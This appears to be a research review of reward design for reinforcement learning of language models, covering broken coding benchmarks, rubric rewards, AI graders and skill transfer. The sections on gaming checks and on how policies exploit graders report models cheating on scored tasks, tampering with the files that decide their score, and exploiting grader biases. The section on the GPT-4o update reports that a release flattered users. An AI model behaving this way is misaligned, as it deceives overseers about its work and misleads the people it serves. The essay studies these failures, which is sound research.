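In a smaller 2025 comparison, METR's own staff reviewed one model's work on 18 tasks and found that changes that passed the tests often still needed work before anyone could use them. Those tasks were much larger than the ones in the later study. The human solutions changed more than 500 lines of code on average, against about 17 in the later study, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable.

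METR does not claim that the gap reflects a fixed limit on what the models can do. Each model had one attempt, while a human programmer would normally revise after a reviewer's comments. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and current models may do better. The study also can't show that training on tests caused the poor style.

GPT-5 passed the tests on almost as many problems as Claude Sonnet 4.5 (61 against 63), but its code quality was substantially worse. Most of the improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality. Developers can evidently improve qualities that the tests don't measure, although METR's data don't show how.

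### Faults in the tests

In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. At least 59.4% of the audited problems, or about 82, had tests that reject correct solutions. That rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because the audit covered problems that models often failed rather than a random sample. The 82 problems make up about 16% of the benchmark, but 362 problems were not audited.

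METR's maintainers looked at 27 problems on which the tests had rejected an AI model's change, and they would have accepted the change in only one case. The two findings are compatible, because a test that can reject good solutions may still correctly reject a particular attempt, and 27 problems is a small sample.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement, and then audited it. The best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks, AI agents with access to the code examined them, and a researcher made the final decision. This process found 200 broken tasks. Separately, five experienced engineers reviewed each task and found 249 broken. OpenAI settled on an estimate that about 30% of the tasks were broken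 and withdrew its recommendation.

Some tests required details that the instructions never mentioned, and some instructions omitted requirements or suggested the wrong behaviour. These faults penalise good work. Other tests covered too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete solution could pass. The engineers considered this the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks.

If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. It may have benefited from weak tests, guessed the missing details from the surrounding code, or seen the solutions in its training data. The score doesn't show which. Using such tests as rewards trains a model to guess at requirements the task doesn't state, and to leave work unfinished where the tests don't check it.

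### Gaming the check

People also game tests. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in South Carolina who was caught in 1989 after giving her pupils answers to a statewide test to improve her own performance rating. She knew that this was cheating. OpenAI once trained a simple RL system on a boat-racing game and rewarded it with the game's points. As Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield recount, the boat circled, hitting targets that gave points, and never finished the race. It is harder to call this cheating, because the system had no notion of a race apart from the points.

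Current language models can often describe what a task is for, so it is more natural to call it cheating when one of them bypasses that purpose. They also have more opportunities to cheat, because an agent may be able to affect the files or programs that determine its score. The model's intentions make no immediate difference to training. A shortcut that earns the reward with less work than the honest solution can quickly become common.

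Cheating also makes it harder to measure what a model can do. METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the attempts in which the model cheated. Counting those attempts as failures may underestimate the model, which might have solved the tasks honestly if it had found no shortcut, while counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do.

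### Feeds ranked by engagement

Social media companies have optimised an incomplete measure on a very large scale. Many choose which posts to show by predicting clicks, replies and time spent. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell link clickbait, misinformation and addiction to the difference between these measures and what people value. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite research suggesting that optimising for clicks can also reduce people's long-term use of a network, and say that Facebook has acknowledged this.

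Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested this by asking users about posts that Twitter's engagement-based ranking had selected and posts from a chronological feed. The ranking showed people more emotional posts and more hostility towards political opponents than the chronological feed did, and users did not prefer the political posts it chose. The measure left out whether people were glad to have seen a post, even though the computer counted engagement correctly and nobody had tampered with the count.

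Clicks and survey answers are both proxies for what people want, and the audit shows that they can disagree, so a system that maximises one may not satisfy the other. The audit doesn't prove that the survey answers are the more accurate proxy. One could argue that clicks show what people really want, while survey answers show what they would like to want.

### Repairing the reward

A designer can try to add what a reward leaves out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that this can work in theory if the designer keeps revising the reward. At each stage, the reward should contain the attributes that bring the most value for the resources they use. The true value is then certain to rise for a while, as long as the system wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with how often the designer steps in. In their feed example, a designer who checked when all four attributes had reached 5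 would see that none deserved priority, and could stop there.

They also consider a system that leaves every omitted attribute unchanged, so that any gain in the reward is a real gain. But the system would then have to protect many things that nobody has written down, which is close to the original problem of a reward that leaves out part of the job.

Remedies have had mixed results in practice. With reward models, stopping optimisation early limits the damage but doesn't improve the proxy, and adding data helps slowly. Aouad and colleagues cite work in which combining several reward models, or scoring answers cautiously, reduced overoptimisation. Milli and colleagues tried ranking posts by users' stated preferences instead of engagement. Users saw less angry and partisan content, but the change may also have shown them more posts from their own political side, an effect the new score didn't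 account for.

Tests for code have been through several rounds of repair. SWE-bench Verified was a corrected benchmark, in which people had tried to screen out tests that reject valid solutions. SWE-bench Pro was meant to improve on it, but about 30% of its tasks turned out to be broken. But OpenAI reports that AI agents now make it practical to look for faults that were once too expensive to find. Agents can run the tests, read the code and study failed attempts on hundreds of tasks.

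These audits are better at finding faulty checks than missing criteria. An engineer can compare a test with its instructions and see that they disagree, and cheating often leaves traces in the record of what the agent did. But if neither the test nor the instructions mentions maintainability, there is no disagreement to find, and the omission may only become visible when somebody has to change the code a year later. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) use the term "counterfeit utility" for output that meets every measurable target but fails to do what people intended. They predict from an economic model that it will become more common as producing work gets cheaper and checking it doesn't, but they have not measured how much of it exists.

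Another approach is to reward a final outcome that already includes the omitted parts. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare this to selling a firm to the person who runs it. A system that tags photographs for a social network, for example, might also earn reward for the size of the network and lose it for bad publicity. In the opinion essay *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that AI systems improved only against benchmarks will become good at benchmarks, and that real progress needs feedback from voters, customers or profits.

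Final outcomes reveal failures that a test misses, but they bring back the problem of credit assignment, since one badly tagged photograph among millions will hardly affect the size of the network. They can also be incomplete. Advertising revenue is a real outcome for the company that earns it, but it was one of the two attributes in the reward that made the example feed worse.

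## Can human judgement be turned into a reward?

Someone repairing an incomplete reward has to decide which omissions matter and how much they matter. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb call this judgement in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (2019), and separate it from prediction. Prediction estimates which state the world is in, while judgement works out the payoff of each possible action in each state. Textbook decision theory takes these payoffs as known, but the paper examines how people come to know them.

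One of their examples is a bank deciding whether to approve a card payment. A model can estimate the chance of fraud, but the bank also needs four payoffs. The figures below are invented and assume a $200 purchase.

| | Genuine payment | Fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | +$4 in fees | −$200 |
| Refuse | −$10 for annoying the customer | $0 |

If p is the chance of fraud, approving is worth 4(1 − p) − 200p and refusing is worth −10(1 − p). The bank should therefore approve whenever p is below 14 ÷ 214, or about 6.5%. Suppose annoying a customer costs $50 rather than $10, because some customers switch to another card. The threshold rises to 54 ÷ 254, or about 21%. With a 10% chance of fraud, the bank should refuse the payment if annoyance costs $10 and approve it if annoyance costs $50, although the prediction is the same. Fees and fraud losses appear in the bank's accounts, but the cost of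 annoyance doesn't, so someone has to estimate it.

In RL, the reward serves as the payoff table. An optimiser can find the best action under any table, including a wrong one. If the bank rewarded a policy only for stopping fraud, it would in effect give no weight to annoying customers, and the policy could earn the highest reward by refusing every payment.

Agrawal and colleagues also show that perfect prediction can be worthless without judgement. Suppose a safe action always yields 6. There are two equally likely states, and in each, independently, a risky action has an even chance of yielding 10 or 0. Someone who knows the state but not the payoffs expects 5 from the risky action, so they still take the safe 6. Someone who knows the payoff in each state but not which state they are in takes the risk only when it yields 10 in both, which happens a quarter of the time, and averages 7. Someone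 who knows both the state and the payoffs averages 8.

### Whether machines can take over judgement

The economists' model assumes that only people can work out payoffs. They thought this reasonable because no AI system of the time could infer what people value, except through simple experiments in closed settings. But they had already noted in *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018) that whenever a person overrules a machine because of a hidden drawback, the decision becomes data. With enough of these decisions, a machine could learn to predict the judgement. They expected the machine to fall short on rare events, where privacy made data unavailable, and where workers sabotaged the training of their own replacements.

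Catalini and colleagues go further, arguing that agents able to simulate the consequences of their actions will soon work out the best action in each state for themselves. On this view, judgement is only a temporary human advantage, and the lasting shortage is of people's time to verify what agents have done. They don't test this prediction.

However, simulating consequences mainly improves prediction. A system could foresee exactly how an operation would affect a violinist's hand without knowing how much pain she would accept to keep playing. To learn that, it would need evidence about her, such as her past choices or what she says. Language models start with a lot of general evidence about what people value, because people have written so much about it. The assumption that only people can judge therefore looks too strong now, but how well a machine can judge depends on how people's values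 get into its reward.

### Learning from preferences

The most established method, the reward model, relies on people's choices between pairs of answers and doesn't ask for their reasons. Developers fit its score for each answer, r, so that

P(A chosen over B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. A gap of 1 between two scores means a 73% chance that a rater picks the higher-scoring option, and a gap of 2 means 88%.

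The method needs many comparisons. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, add that reward models tend to pick up superficial features, such as length and formatting, along with the raters' biases. When developers optimise too far, the policy exploits these errors and quality starts to fall.

The formula also doesn't show why a vote was split. If 60% of raters choose A, the reward gap settles near 0.41 whether every rater was slightly unsure or 60% firmly wanted A and 40% firmly wanted B.

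#### The GPT-4o update

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from ChatGPT's users are a cheaper source of preferences. OpenAI added a reward based on these clicks when training an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and released the update on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered people, praised poor ideas and encouraged angry or impulsive users. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

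OpenAI later said that the new reward and several other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. Its automated tests had looked good, and users in a small trial had seemed to like the model. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the model anyway.

The episode shows that approval can be a poor measure of what helps someone, although OpenAI changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much harm came from the clicks alone. A click records how an answer felt at the time. A person with a bad business plan may enjoy hearing that it is brilliant and find out a year later that it isn't. More clicks of the same kind would only have measured that enjoyment more precisely.

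### Scoring answers with a rubric

When developers use a rubric as a reward, each criterion has a weight. An AI grader decides which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the combined weight of those criteria divided by the total weight. People have to supply either the criteria or good reference answers that a language model can use to write the criteria.

One medical rubric from Gunjal and colleagues is for grading answers about how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg patient with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (a unit of dose) for a full correction, but the reference answer recommends about 150 because correcting too fast is risky. The table applies a slightly shortened version of the rubric to two invented answers, one that recommends the full 780 and shows its working, and one that recommends 150 and explains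 why but shows no working.

| Criterion | Weight | Full dose, with working | Safe dose, no working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula | 5 | Met | Not met |
| Recommends about 150 over four hours | 5 | Not met | Met |
| Explains why the first correction is only partial | 4 | Not met | Met |
| Shows the steps to 780, then notes the lower dose | 3 | Partly met | Not met |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 3 | Met | Not met |
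| Says the acidosis is severe and calls for caution | 2 | Partly met | Not met |
| Doesn't ignore the risk of overcorrection | 1 | Not met | Met |
| **Score if partly met counts as not met** | 23 | 8 (35%) | 10 (43%) |
| **Score if partly met counts as met** | 23 | 13 (57%) | 10 (43%) |

A strict grader ranks the safe answer above the dangerous one, but a lenient grader reverses the order, and training with the lenient grader would make dangerous answers more common. The lenient grader still puts the dangerous answer ahead, by 51% to 49%, with the simpler weights that Gunjal and colleagues used in their training runs.

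The weights are payoffs, and here they make a dangerous dose no worse than a missing formula. The designer could fix this by giving zero to any answer with an unsafe dose, but must first realise that the dose matters in a way the other criteria don't. This realisation is judgement in the economists' sense, and the rubric lets an expert exercise it once, in advance, instead of on every answer.

#### Results with rubric rewards

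Gunjal and colleagues used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model on about 20,000 medical questions, and did the same for science. The model made 16 attempts at each question, and GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, graded them. The best results came from showing the grader the whole rubric and asking for a single rating from 1 to 10, instead of adding up the weights of individual criteria. Compared with using a grader that had no rubric, this gave relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors, and of 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. Using the same generic criteria for every question worked less well because they missed what mattered in each case.

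A smaller experiment compared sources of judgement, using 3,500 HealthBench questions for training and 1,000 for testing.

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Grader's rating, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Grader's rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| Rubric written by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |

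A language model wrote rubrics about as useful as the human ones when it was given a reference answer. When it wasn't, its rubrics worked hardly better than rating a response against the reference answer. Much of the useful judgement was apparently already in the reference answers, and the model mostly turned that expertise into a checklist.

GPT-4o-mini graded both the training attempts and the HealthBench test, so part of the gain could come from learning to satisfy that grader. The multiple-choice test largely avoids this problem, and the gain there was much smaller.

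*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes later research that combined automatic checks for closed problems with rubrics for open questions, and in which the two worked better together than either did alone. It also describes rubrics for mathematics that penalise faulty reasoning even when the answer is correct. Checking only against an answer key would miss such faults.

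### Rewarding steps and using verifiers that reason

An expert who can't score a whole piece of work may still see where it went wrong. Developers can therefore reward intermediate steps. In the simplest version, people label each step as good or bad, which takes a lot of expert time.

A program can instead label the steps by finishing the task many times from each point. If six of ten continuations started just before a step succeed, but only two of ten started just after it do, the step probably did harm. This works only where a final check already exists to determine which continuations succeeded. A legal opinion has no such check, so lawyers would have to label the steps.

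Good steps also don't guarantee a good conclusion. *Reading Is Not Using* (2026) examines AI systems that read company filings and recommend investments. A system may correctly retrieve a fact from a filing and then make a recommendation that the fact did not affect. Retrieval is easy to check, but a reward based on it would credit the system for reading the filing even if it didn't use what it read.

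Another approach is a generative verifier, a language model that writes an assessment of an attempt before scoring it. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) improved the scoring without further training. An ordinary AI grader reports only its most probable score, so it often gives two attempts the same score. The paper's method averages all the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. Suppose a grader gives one attempt a 60% chance of deserving 15 out of 20 and a 40% chance of deserving 10, and gives another a 60% chance of deserving 15 and a 40% chance of deserving 19. The ordinary score is 15 for both, but the averages are 13 and 16.6.

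The researchers tested this on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. The verifier, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, had to score a successful attempt above a failed one at the same task. Ordinary scoring produced ties in 27% of comparisons. Using 20 score levels instead of only the most probable one raised accuracy from 73.1% to 77.5%. Scoring each attempt 16 times instead of once raised it from 74.7% to 77.4%. Combining three separate criteria gave 78.3%, against 76.4% for the best single one. When they used the scores as rewards, a robot policy needed about 1.8 times fewer attempts to learn, and a mathematics policy about 1.1 times fewer.

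These improvements are useful but modest, since guessing would be right half the time and the best version still got more than a fifth of the pairs wrong. Terminal-Bench also has tests that show which attempts succeeded, so the experiment measures how well a model can substitute for an existing test. It doesn't measure how well a model can judge work that can't be tested this way, like a letter of condolence.

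### How policies exploit AI graders

Averaging a grader's repeated scores reduces random error but not bias. A grader may be biased towards long answers, flattery or statements that the answer is correct, according to *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). A policy can raise its reward by exploiting these biases instead of improving its answers.

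Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often this happens. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, once with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and once with a stronger model, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 training steps, three frontier models from different companies rechecked the same answers against the criteria that the grader had newly marked as met.

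With the weaker grader, the share of new credits that all three models rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger grader, the share stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. Before training, the weaker grader had agreed with the three models' majority on 83% of medical criteria. A grader's accuracy on ordinary answers can therefore greatly overstate its reliability once a policy has trained against it. *Rubricon* (2026) reports high agreement between experts and an AI grader that checks one criterion at a time, but this agreement may also overstate how reliable the grader would be after such training.

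The most common mistake was to accept an answer that met only part of a criterion, as the lenient grader did with the bicarbonate dose. Others were to credit a claim that the answer only implied, or one that was on the right topic but made a different point. The stronger grader made about a seventh as many mistakes, in nearly the same proportions. Even with the weaker grader, the policy's HealthBench score rose until step 200, so some of the early learning was real. By step 450 the policy had lost a quarter of that gain.

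#### When the grader is right and the rubric is wrong

A better grader can't add a criterion that the rubric omits. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three frontier models compare a policy's medical answers from before and after it was trained with the stronger grader. The models preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of questions when they had the rubric, but preferred the original policy's answers on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

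This probably happened because 90.2% of the rubrics' weight was on things an answer should contain, and only 8.6% on errors or unwanted content. A doctor can list the facts that belong in an answer much more easily than all the ways it could mislead. The policy learned to write longer answers with more claims, and more of the claims were wrong. Gunjal and colleagues had a related problem. Removing the criteria about pitfalls from their AI-written rubrics made no difference to the results, perhaps because those criteria did not cover the mistakes that mattered.

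Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration only once and did not test their explanation by changing the weights. The overall verdicts came from AI models, which may be biased towards shorter answers. Such a bias would not explain the fall in factual correctness, however. The three models also agreed with medical and science experts on individual criteria about as well as experts agree with each other.

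Some ways of making a rubric harder to exploit take little extra effort. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes a random part of each rubric at every training step, so that the policy can't rely on the same weaknesses throughout training. Removing 30–50% of the criteria worked best, and raised the scores given by a stronger grader by up to 3% on one benchmark and 7% on another. *RubricArmor* (2026) starts earlier, while a language model is still writing the rubric, by looking for poor answers that would earn full marks. Neither method can identify something that doctors care about but nobody has mentioned.

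### What more data can settle

More data can help most when experts agree about what is good but can't explain why. If editors shown pairs of opening chapters consistently choose the same one from each pair, a reward model can learn the pattern in their choices without anyone describing it. The main limit is how often similar cases occur. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, in *Human Judgment and AI Pricing*, assume that people learn a payoff only by experiencing the state in question. A company that merges with a rival once in thirty years has little such experience for a reward model to learn from.

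When experts disagree, the value of more data depends on why. Some disagreement is inconsistency, as when METR's maintainers approved only 68% of the changes that their own projects had already accepted. If each reviewer is independently right 70% of the time, a majority vote among five reviewers will be right 84% of the time, and among fifteen, 95%. Other disagreements are about facts. If two doctors expect different results from a treatment, a clinical trial may settle the matter, but more opinions won't.

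Reviewers may disagree because they hold different standards. If 70% of editors like spare prose and 30% like ornate prose, asking a thousand more will measure the split more precisely but won't resolve it. A developer can train on the majority's choices, build a separate reward for each taste, or let the user pick, but the ratings alone can't determine which of these is right.

Data helps least when the right aim depends on whose interests count. The bank's payoff table included the cost to the bank of annoying a customer but not the harm to the customer, who may be stranded at a petrol station at night with a card that doesn't work. A survey could estimate that harm but couldn't establish how much of it should outweigh a dollar of the bank's losses, a question the bank and its customers have reasons to answer differently. Someone has to settle that question through a law, a contract or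 a management decision before anyone can write the reward. Even Catalini and colleagues, who expect machines to take over most judgement, leave such conflicts to people.

These difficulties can look the same in the data. A vote of 60 to 40 might reflect careless raters, different tastes or opposed interests, and a reward model will produce the same reward gap of 0.41 in each case. Developers would have to ask raters for their reasons, or ask the same people again later, to learn which it was.

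### How much professional work a rubric can cover

Optimists can argue that most professional work breaks down into criteria that someone can check. Gunjal and colleagues point out that an ordinary verifiable reward is a rubric with one criterion, so a sum and a medical consultation differ partly in degree. Doctors wrote about 48,000 criteria for HealthBench, and other researchers have built similar rubrics for law, finance and consulting. A good tax memo cites the right provisions, gets the figures right, states the deadline and warns of the main risks, and a competent grader can check each of these. Writing the criteria takes expert time, but the same rubric can then score every attempt at the task. As graders improve, they should make fewer of the mistakes that policies exploit.

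The opposing argument is that the most valuable part of human judgement is the part nobody can list. A lawyer's best advice may be not to sue, but a rubric for the court filing applies only once the client has decided to sue. Catalini and colleagues observe that even a client who recognises good work may be unable to write the standard into a contract, because it is tacit and depends on the case. They predict that as measurable work gets cheaper, pay will move to work that remains unmeasured.

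The two arguments are compatible, because one is about how many parts of a job people can check and the other is about how much the remaining parts are worth. A rubric could cover nine-tenths of a lawyer's tasks and still miss most of what clients pay for. Counting criteria can't show whether it does. A more informative test would have clients or senior professionals judge finished work without a rubric, and track how closely their verdicts follow the rubric's scores as a policy trains. When Mahmoud and colleagues ran a version of this test with AI models as judges, the rubric scores rose but the overall verdicts got worse.

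## Does skill trained on scored tasks carry over to tasks nobody scores?

A model may learn the parts of a job that no rubric captures without a separate reward for them. A lawyer who learns to reason carefully about contracts will probably also give better advice on whether to sue, and a model trained on problems with checkable answers might improve in the same way. If skill carries over that far, developers could train a model on mathematics and code and get better legal advice as a by-product. The model could then do tasks that it can't practise for lack of a good score. If skill doesn't carry over, someone has to build a reward for each kind of work, and RL can't reach the work that nobody can score.

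A model trained on algebra might get better at new algebra problems, at chemistry questions with answer keys, or at advising a client, which has no answer key. The evidence for improvement gets weaker in that order, because an experiment has to score the results somehow to measure improvement.

### New problems of the same type

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 7,500 mathematics problems and tested it on others. Training with GRPO raised its accuracy from 64.5% to 77.5% on the standard MATH-500 set and from 7.4% to 10.8% on the much harder 2025 AIME. In one run of 20 passes through the training problems, success on those problems rose from about 69% to 77% after the fifth pass, but accuracy on unseen problems stayed at about 72%.

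Skill can also carry over between kinds of mathematics. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) describes a model trained to find counterexamples, without any problems from the standard mathematics benchmarks. Its score on MATH-500 still rose from 13% to 65%. The paper credits the RL stage with the transfer, although a model trained only by imitation had already reached 55%. The starting score is also oddly low. Another group measured 71.6% on the same test for a 4-billion-parameter model from the Qwen3 family with no further training, so part of the gain may be ability that the model already had but the test conditions had hidden.

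### More ability or more reliability?

A higher score can mean that a model solves problems it could never solve before, or that it more often solves problems it used to get right occasionally. Researchers try to tell these apart with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a model solves problem A on 30% of attempts and problem B on 2%. After RL it solves A on 90% of attempts and never solves B.

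| Attempts (k) | A before RL | B before RL | Average before RL | Average after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 2% | 16% | 45% |
| 4 | 76% | 8% | 42% | 50% |
| 16 | 99.7% | 28% | 64% | 50% |
| 256 | 100% | 99.4% | 99.7% | 50% |

The trained model looks nearly three times as good as the original when each gets one attempt per problem, but only half as good when each gets 256. This is because RL has made the model reliable at A but eliminated its rare solutions to B.

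Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this kind of crossover in mathematics, programming and visual problems. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model (the model before RL) solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. On the AIME, the base model could also solve nearly every problem that the trained model could. They concluded that current RL made models more reliable without giving them new ways to reason. Distillation, in which a model imitates a stronger model's solutions, did expand the range of problems the imitating model could solve.

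Guessing is unlikely to explain the base model's mathematics results, even with 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues read the model's reasoning on 25 very hard problems that it had solved from a school mathematics benchmark, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. Guessing is even less likely to explain the programming results, because a guess would have to pass every test.

A month later, researchers at NVIDIA reached the opposite conclusion in a study called ProRL. They ran RL for much longer on a small model, with a wider mix of tasks that included logic puzzles. The trained model solved some tasks that the base model failed no matter how many attempts it made.

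The two results can both be true. A fall in average pass@k shows that a model lost more solutions than it gained, but it may still have gained some. ProRL is evidence that RL can add solutions under favourable conditions, but not that ordinary training runs do. A model may also be able to solve a problem even if it fails every attempt in a large sample. If it succeeds on 0.5% of attempts, it will fail 256 in a row about 28% of the time.

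#### Why pass@k can fall while a model learns

Chen and colleagues explain how a model can learn new solutions while its average pass@256 falls. If one attempt in a group of eight succeeds, the estimated success rate is 1/8, and pass@256 is already practically 100%. More training on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it can make the model's answers less varied, which reduces its chances on other problems. Between the fifth and twentieth training passes, average accuracy on two hard benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

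They also tracked individual problems and found that some the base model had failed 256 times became solvable early in training, but over time a larger number stopped being solvable. When they trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. GRPO gets no training signal when every attempt at a problem fails, so they gave each failed attempt a negative reward, which made the model less likely to repeat its mistakes. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) likewise found that RL is safest where correct answers are already common and can lose solutions that only repeated sampling finds.

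A refined version of the method by Chen and colleagues raised pass@256 on the 2025 AIME from 53.3% to 63.3%. The AIME has only 30 problems a year, so the gain is three problems.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, combined RL with a little imitation. In each of three rounds, they found problems that a model could barely solve or couldn't solve in 256 attempts, and trained it to imitate a teacher's solutions to 20 of them before RL resumed. Across five models, average pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while plain RL lowered it by 0.5. The new ideas may have come from the teacher, so the experiment doesn't show that RL alone could have produced them. But it suggests that RL can turn a few demonstrations into a skill that works on many other problems.

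#### Longer tasks

The case for new ability is stronger when a task takes many steps. Suppose a task has 50 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time will complete the task about once in 70,000 attempts, so even with 256 attempts it has only a 0.4% chance of success. If training raises its accuracy per step to 95%, it will succeed on 7.7% of single attempts. The model can now do a task that was practically impossible before, only because it has become more reliable at each step. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RL builds new chains of reasoning in this way, by making the simpler steps more dependable.

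Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, studied a model that could search a collection of documents. To answer "What is the nationality of the director of Film X?", the model must find the director's name before it can search for the nationality. They trained one copy with RL and another by imitating expert searches, using the same 200 problems, then gave each copy 64 attempts at every test question. Of 100 questions that required linked searches like this, the base model could solve 77, the RL model 81 and the imitation-trained model 73.

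The gain over the base model is small. Of the six questions that only one of the two models solved, the RL model solved five. If training had made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 22% of the time. The comparison with imitation is more convincing, since the RL model solved nine of the ten questions that only it or the imitator solved. The training didn't carry over to mathematics, where the base and RL models each solved 84 of 100 problems.

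In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) placed a base model and its RL-trained version in identical situations partway through a task and compared their next actions. The trained model chose the better action in only 46.8% of situations in a programming task and 42.8% in a simple navigation game. But when the researchers inserted a mistake just before, it did better in about two-thirds of cases. After a mistake, it finished the programming task 38.5% of the time, against 22.9% for the base model.

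On these tasks, training mainly improved the model's ability to recover from errors rather than the accuracy of each step. The benefit shrank, and sometimes reversed, when the model had few turns to recover. An agent that can undo a bad edit to a file may therefore be much less dependable when transferring money, since its first mistake may be final. Varying the number of turns during training reduced the problem.

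*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review, calls it unresolved whether RL produces new behaviour or only sharpens existing behaviour. It suggests that RL mostly sharpens choices where the base model already succeeds, and may produce new behaviour near the limit of the model's ability. Studies of models' internals have not settled the question either. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reports that RL changed a model's outputs without reshaping its internal representations of arithmetic errors, but this evidence concerns only one kind of reasoning.

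Most of these experiments used models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading systems. The dispute also matters less for work without a score, because a correct answer among 256 attempts is useful only if something can pick it out. A client who asks for legal advice needs the first answer to be good, so greater reliability would be valuable even if RL never added any ability, provided the reliability carried over to legal advice.

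### From one scored field to another

In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) built Guru, a collection of 92,000 checkable problems covering mathematics, code, science, logic, simulation (predicting what a program will do without running it) and questions about tables. They trained models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 problems from one field at a time, then tested them on all six.

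Models improved at mathematics, code and science even when the training came from another field, but they improved substantially at logic, simulation and tables only when trained on those fields directly. Cheng and colleagues argue that the models had seen a great deal of mathematics, code and science in pretraining, so almost any RL could bring out existing ability, while the other fields required them to learn something new. The results fit this explanation, but the experiment didn't vary the pretraining, so some other difference between the two groups of fields might be responsible.

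*When Domains Interact* (2026), a later study, found much the same. A 4-billion-parameter model gained about 20 percentage points on MATH-500 whether it had trained on mathematics, science, logic or puzzles. Its science scores improved somewhat with training in other domains, but its logic and puzzle scores barely rose without training on their own data. Since puzzles are unlikely to have taught the model as much mathematics as mathematics did, training in any of the four domains probably taught it to work through problems carefully or to present answers in the expected form.

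Transfer also varies between models trained on the same subject. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) compared more than 20 openly available models that were strong at mathematics. Some were also better at other reasoning and at ordinary tasks such as following instructions, but others had improved only at mathematics. Because different developers built these models in different ways, the comparison alone can't show what caused the difference.

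Whether skill carries over probably depends partly on the training method. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained copies of the same 4-billion-parameter model on 5,000 examples each. Training the model to imitate written mathematics solutions lowered its score on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, from 43.4% to 10.1%. RL on mathematics left the score at 43.4%. RL may disturb a model's other abilities less because it starts from the model's own attempts, while imitation can pull the model towards the style of its examples.

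### From answer keys to open-ended requests

Yin and colleagues also tested whether training with an answer key makes a model better at conversation, which has no correct answers to check against. They varied the training prompts and the kind of reward separately to see which mattered. The table gives some of their results, in percent. AIME is the average over three years of the contest, HumanEval tests programming, and the last two columns show how often an AI judge preferred the model's replies to a reference model's.

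| Training prompts and reward | MATH-500 | AIME | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No RL | 71.6 | 7.7 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, answer key | 79.8 | 14.3 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Questions from many fields, answers checked by a model | 77.6 | 12.1 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
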